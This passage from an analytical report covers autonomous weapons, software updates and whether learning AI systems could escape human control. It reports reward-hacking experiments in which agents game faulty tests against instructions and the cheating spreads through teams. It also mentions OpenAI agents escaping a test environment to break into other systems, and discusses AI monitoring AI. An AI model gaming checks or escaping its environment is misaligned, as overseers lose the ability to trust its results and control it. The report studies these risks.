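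The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore couldn't install a new model every five hours, as Cursor does, unless officials had agreed to it. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor them and take corrective action.

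It is less clear whether the new directive will be stricter or looser. Under the memorandum, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace as a result. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He added that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology.

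Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. If he is right, even a yearly review would be too slow.

### China, France and the Red Cross

China is unusual in naming learning as a characteristic of unacceptable weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks listed five such characteristics: a lethal payload, no human involvement at any point in the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and "evolution". Evolution here means that the weapon learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

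The paper appears to call a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. If so, a weapon that learned in use but had a working off switch would not qualify. The paper accepts highly autonomous weapons as long as people can suspend them at any time. No army would have much use for a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could never be stopped, so China would give up very little under a ban based on this definition.

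France has been more concerned with who sets a weapon's limits. In a 2016 paper for the same talks, it expected that fully autonomous lethal weapons could teach themselves. In 2021 the ethics committee that advises the French defence minister recommended renouncing weapons that could both change their own operating rules, especially for attacking targets, and act without a human commander's assessment. The committee would accept weapons with some autonomy if they stayed within a framework set by commanders. Under this approach, a weapon could perhaps learn to steer better, but it could not learn to attack a new type of target.

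In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross took the broadest position, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban would probably cover a weapon that altered its own targeting in use, but it might also cover one that no longer learns if its model is opaque enough. The committee also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the duration, area and scale of any others' operations. These limits would restrict learning too, because a weapon that works for an hour in one small area has little time to drift before someone can inspect it.

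States could write any of these tests into the instrument they agreed in November 2026 to work on. The Red Cross's test would be the hardest to evade by relabelling a learning weapon, but lawyers could disagree widely about what "sufficiently" means.

### When the old version is the danger

Slow updates can also kill people. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery should have tried to intercept it, but the battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours. Over that time a rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second, so the radar looked in the wrong place.

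The General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, found that the Army had already written a correction. The Army released the tested correction on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack killed the soldiers. Between those dates, the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, which came from an ordinary bug in software that did not learn.

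A thinking enemy creates such faults deliberately. Suppose a city's warning network detects 90 per cent of the 20 drones that attack each night and misses two. The enemy fits quieter engines, detection drops to 60 per cent, and the network now misses eight. Until the defenders update the software, six more drones go undetected each night than before. If they took a week to collect new recordings, about as long as Zvook needs, and another week to approve the update, 84 extra drones would go undetected, 42 of them during the approval week.

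Frozen copies also have the same weaknesses, so a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the rest. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists goal misgeneralisation among the dangers of these weapons. This happens when a system learns an aim that matches its makers' intentions in training but departs from them in new conditions. Freezing the model would preserve that fault until someone found it.

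Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test weapons against adversaries who adapt, and to show before fielding that they can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

These are strong arguments for fast updates but weaker ones for learning on board. Ukrainian firms and Cursor already update their models quickly without onboard learning, although Cursor's tests involve no flying. A small attack drone flies for an hour or less and then destroys itself. Whatever it learned would be lost unless it sent the data to a computer elsewhere, where people could also check it.

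Learning on board makes more sense for a machine that works alone for weeks, such as an underwater vehicle, or for equipment that must respond to an unfamiliar radar signal within seconds, such as the jammers that a DARPA programme began developing in 2012. But when a system learns quickly from an enemy's behaviour, the enemy can also mislead it quickly.

How thoroughly an update should be checked depends on how much harm the software can do. A warning network can install an update overnight and restore the old version in the morning, because a false alarm usually leads only to unnecessary use of a radar. A faulty update to software that selects targets could kill people before anyone thought to revert it. While an army waits for a safer version, it can let pilots choose the targets again, if their radio links still work.

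## Could an unrestricted field of learning systems slip out of control?

The argument that learning systems could slip out of human control usually has four premises:

1. Competition between companies and between armies leaves the field largely unrestricted.
2. Developers let systems learn in use, or build their own successors, with little supervision.
3. These systems acquire aims or methods that nobody chose.
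4. People notice too late, or can't correct the systems once they do.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think there is only a 24 per cent chance that all four are true. That is still a high probability for an outcome this serious, but a good argument for one premise can easily be mistaken for a good argument for the conclusion.

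People also treat evidence of one kind of independent development as evidence of another. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an opinion essay by Rebecca Gordon, begins with OpenAI agents that got out of a closed test environment in 2026 and broke into another company's systems. Gordon asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping an army's control, and says this is already happening in Ukraine, citing the Zaporizhzhia strike. But people had chosen that drone's destination and the kinds of object it looked for, so the strike is better evidence of an army's disregard for civilians than of a machine escaping its control.

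### How far competition removes restrictions

Armies are competing. By 2024, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 16 countries had at least 24 models of loitering munition between them, and China and Russia were aiming to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. The competition could also make wars more frequent. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so starting a war does it less political damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this would be true even if the machines obeyed the laws of war and killed no more civilians than soldiers do.

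Governments have done little to restrain developers. States failed to agree on a clear treaty mandate in November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

At least one AI company would like the whole industry to slow down but won't do it alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The next month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, concludes that the company will let outside evaluators in but will otherwise slow down only if its rivals do too. By this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if it fails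 at this.

Still, "largely unrestricted" is too strong for the field as a whole. Medical devices and aircraft face strict rules on learning software, and most autonomous weapons in the United States need two rounds of senior approval. Competition also gives armies a reason to be careful, since a weapon that might attack its own side is of little use. But this caution protects an army's own soldiers much better than it protects civilians on the other side, whose deaths may do the attacker little harm. The premise about competition is most accurate for cheap weapons aimed at enemy towns and for research inside AI companies.

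### No known weapon that learns in use

There is no well-documented case of a weapon in service that changes its own target recognition through experience. Ukrainian companies retrain their detectors between missions. The Russian tests over Zaporizhzhia probably work similarly, if Colonel Minaiev is right that the Russians are looking for mistakes to fix. Published accounts of the code on the Molniya computers mention no software for learning in flight.

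There is no public case, but armies keep secrets, so a hidden one could exist. Adaptive radar jammers are probably the most likely example. A jammer that learned the wrong thing might fail to protect an aircraft, which is serious, but it would not choose people to kill.

Advertising adds to the confusion. When a manufacturer says a weapon "uses machine learning", it normally means that engineers trained the software before release. A phone that recognises faces in photographs uses machine learning in the same sense. Even Gaak, the robot that supposedly learned to escape, had settings that people changed between generations.

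The premise about supervision is therefore mostly false for today's weapons if it means they retrain themselves. People may still supervise them badly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think "human in the loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase, because it can now describe a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Such a person would probably not notice if a recent update had made the detector worse.

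An army could also start using systems that learn in use in its offices. If a headquarters used a note-keeping AI agent, like the one that learned to grant refunds, to list possible targets, the agent would learn from experience even though every model in it was frozen. To prevent this, a rule against online learning would have to cover the agent's notes and tools as well as its models' parameters.

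### Copies that nobody can recall

Once anyone can download a trained model or a flight program, its developer cannot recall it the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The developer does not know everyone who has it, some users may not want it repaired, and anyone who has it can copy it.

Suppose a laboratory publishes navigation software for small drones, learns that a militia is using it and takes it down. By then 1,000 people have copies. The laboratory persuades 990 of them to delete the software, which would be an extraordinary success. If each of the other ten passes it on to two people a month, and everyone who receives it does the same, the number of copies triples every month:

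| Months after the withdrawal | Copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 270 |
| 5 | 2,430 |

If the laboratory had sold drones instead and got 990 of them back, there would still be ten drones after five months, or fewer if some had crashed.

Corrections to a downloadable model spread less well than the model itself. The laboratory could publish a new version that refused to fly with extra weight, but only people who wanted this restriction would install it. Cursor can replace its coding model for every customer within hours because the model runs on computers that the company controls. The publisher of a downloadable model cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

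Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons will inevitably become available worldwide and that restrictions on hardware or software are futile. The spread is probably unstoppable, but copied software becomes less useful over time. A detector trained on last year's vehicles gets worse as the enemy changes its camouflage, unless the group using it can retrain it. Navigation software lasts longer because hills and rivers seldom change. Restrictions that delay a group by a year could therefore be useful for detectors but make little difference for navigation software.

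This kind of independent development can happen even if no machine has aims of its own. Each owner may have perfect control over each drone and be able to land it at any moment, but people lose the ability to stop the technology from spreading or to correct it everywhere. For someone living under the drones, that may be just as bad as owners losing control of them, but an off switch would not solve it.

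### Faster AI research at Anthropic

The best evidence about AI building AI comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

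The published part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

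METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, on the simplest reading Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, but this also stops outsiders from checking how fast Anthropic is going.

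Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much the researchers themselves must have sped up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which means research on methods is going three times as fast.

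That research needs people's work, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *E*. If both are equally important, a simple formula for its speed is

speed = *k*√(*L* × *E*)

where *k* is a constant. To triple the speed without more computing power, Anthropic would need nine times as much work from its people. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the formula is crude, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

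Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects models to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its reasons, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), were its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

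Acting on expectations makes sense here, because benchmark scores describe models that already exist, and a company that waited for the scores would always decide late. But outsiders can't check the expectation, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, along with other material.

Observation alone had already given a borderline result. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in a private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

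This does not show that AI systems at Anthropic build their successors alone. Under the policy, a model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this.

The evidence supports part of the premise about supervision. If each researcher now gets ten times as much done, checkers who used to spend an hour on a piece of work have six minutes, unless Anthropic hires more of them. The company warned investors that some processes may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". It plans to record critical development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and by AI systems. Using AI to monitor AI will work only if the systems can judge one another reliably.

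### How cheating spreads among agents

Experiments published in November 2026 give some reason to doubt that they are. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Such a test might, for instance, require an adding program to return 5 for 2 + 2. A program that adds correctly would return 4 and fail. An agent could cheat by writing a program that recognised the test and returned 5, but the instructions expressly forbade this. It could also stop and report the faulty test.

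In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent had to go on | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone, with no example | 7% |
| Team record still empty, but a notice that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Record with only honest work | 4% |
| Record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
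| Record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Much of the early cheating came from the notice. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no notice. The notice was true and looked harmless, and nobody writing it for a real team would expect it to encourage cheating.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code also cheated. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Removing rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid has not tested this.

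Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the latest work of six neighbours. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. But the ranking of models may depend on the task, since another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

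These results are strong evidence for the part of the premise about unchosen methods, since agents needed no retraining to take up a method that their instructions forbade. The evidence for unchosen aims is much weaker. An agent's own aim should outlast the task. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Whether agents cheated again seems to have depended mostly on what they could still see.

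It could last longer if developers trained a new model on work that contained accepted cheats. Whether this would happen is an open question. Teams of agents that help build their successors are the most obvious place to look, since their work may well end up in training data.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a group of agents. The foundation can't yet tell how much the agents influenced one another, because those that picked up the behaviour may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

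Vaid's tasks all involved programming, not weapons. But a weapon could do great damage without aims of its own. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that uncontrollable behaviour could escalate a conflict, and a drone that used a bad method near a tense border might be enough to do that.

### Noticing late and correcting late

In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. Outside experts were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,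 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is not getting easier.

Late notice can make correction much harder, though not always impossible. In Vaid's teams, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest agent had posted a warning, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. In another experiment, Vaid posted the same warning about a cheat that the system had already accepted, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated. Even after a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent.

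The kind of independent development determines what people can still correct. Anthropic could stop a training run or return to an older model if its staff recognised the problem and its managers accepted the delay. The publisher of a downloaded model may see the problem but be unable to do anything about the copies. An army can't recall a drone that has no radio link, as in Zaporizhzhia, but it can stop launching more.

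### What sceptics reply

One objection to the premise about unchosen aims is that the model on a small drone has little room to form any. An object detector only labels one picture after another. It doesn't plan, and nothing in its output could express a wish to avoid being switched off. This is a good reason not to expect today's attack drones to turn against their owners. But the objection doesn't cover the larger models on computers outside the drone, and it will weaken if GovAI is right that models as capable as today's best could fit on most drones within a few years. It also doesn't address bad methods, since a detector that has learned to find meadows instead of beehives is wrong even if it has no aims.

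Other sceptics point to hardware and logistics, which mainly affect the premise about late correction. Someone has to build a drone, charge it, attach the explosive and launch it. A swarm that stopped responding to commands would run out of power within about an hour and could not build replacements. Software agents depend on data centres, which need electricity and repairs. People therefore have many chances to intervene, and a long campaign by machines against everyone's wishes is very hard to imagine with current equipment.

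However, an hour is long enough to kill people, and the need for supplies is a safeguard only if the people who control them want to stop. Crews launched self-targeting drones at Zaporizhzhia for months. A company racing its competitors could likewise find reasons to keep a data centre running while it investigated a problem. This reply therefore addresses the risk of machines acting against their owners much better than the risk of owners using them recklessly.

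Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most general reply, about the pace of change, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so a doubling there could mean much less improvement on open-ended ones.

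If they are right, people will have more time to notice problems and correct them. Cotra, by contrast, thinks faster research could compound, because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. Her simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. The two views are partly compatible, since a laboratory could make very fast progress while hospitals, courts and ministries took years to use the results.

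Slow institutions may offer the least protection in war. In 2024 Ukraine was approving almost one new type of ground robot a week, and the White House now wants American agencies to deploy AI faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to reform their institutions and make society more resilient rather than rely on slowness as a safeguard. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.
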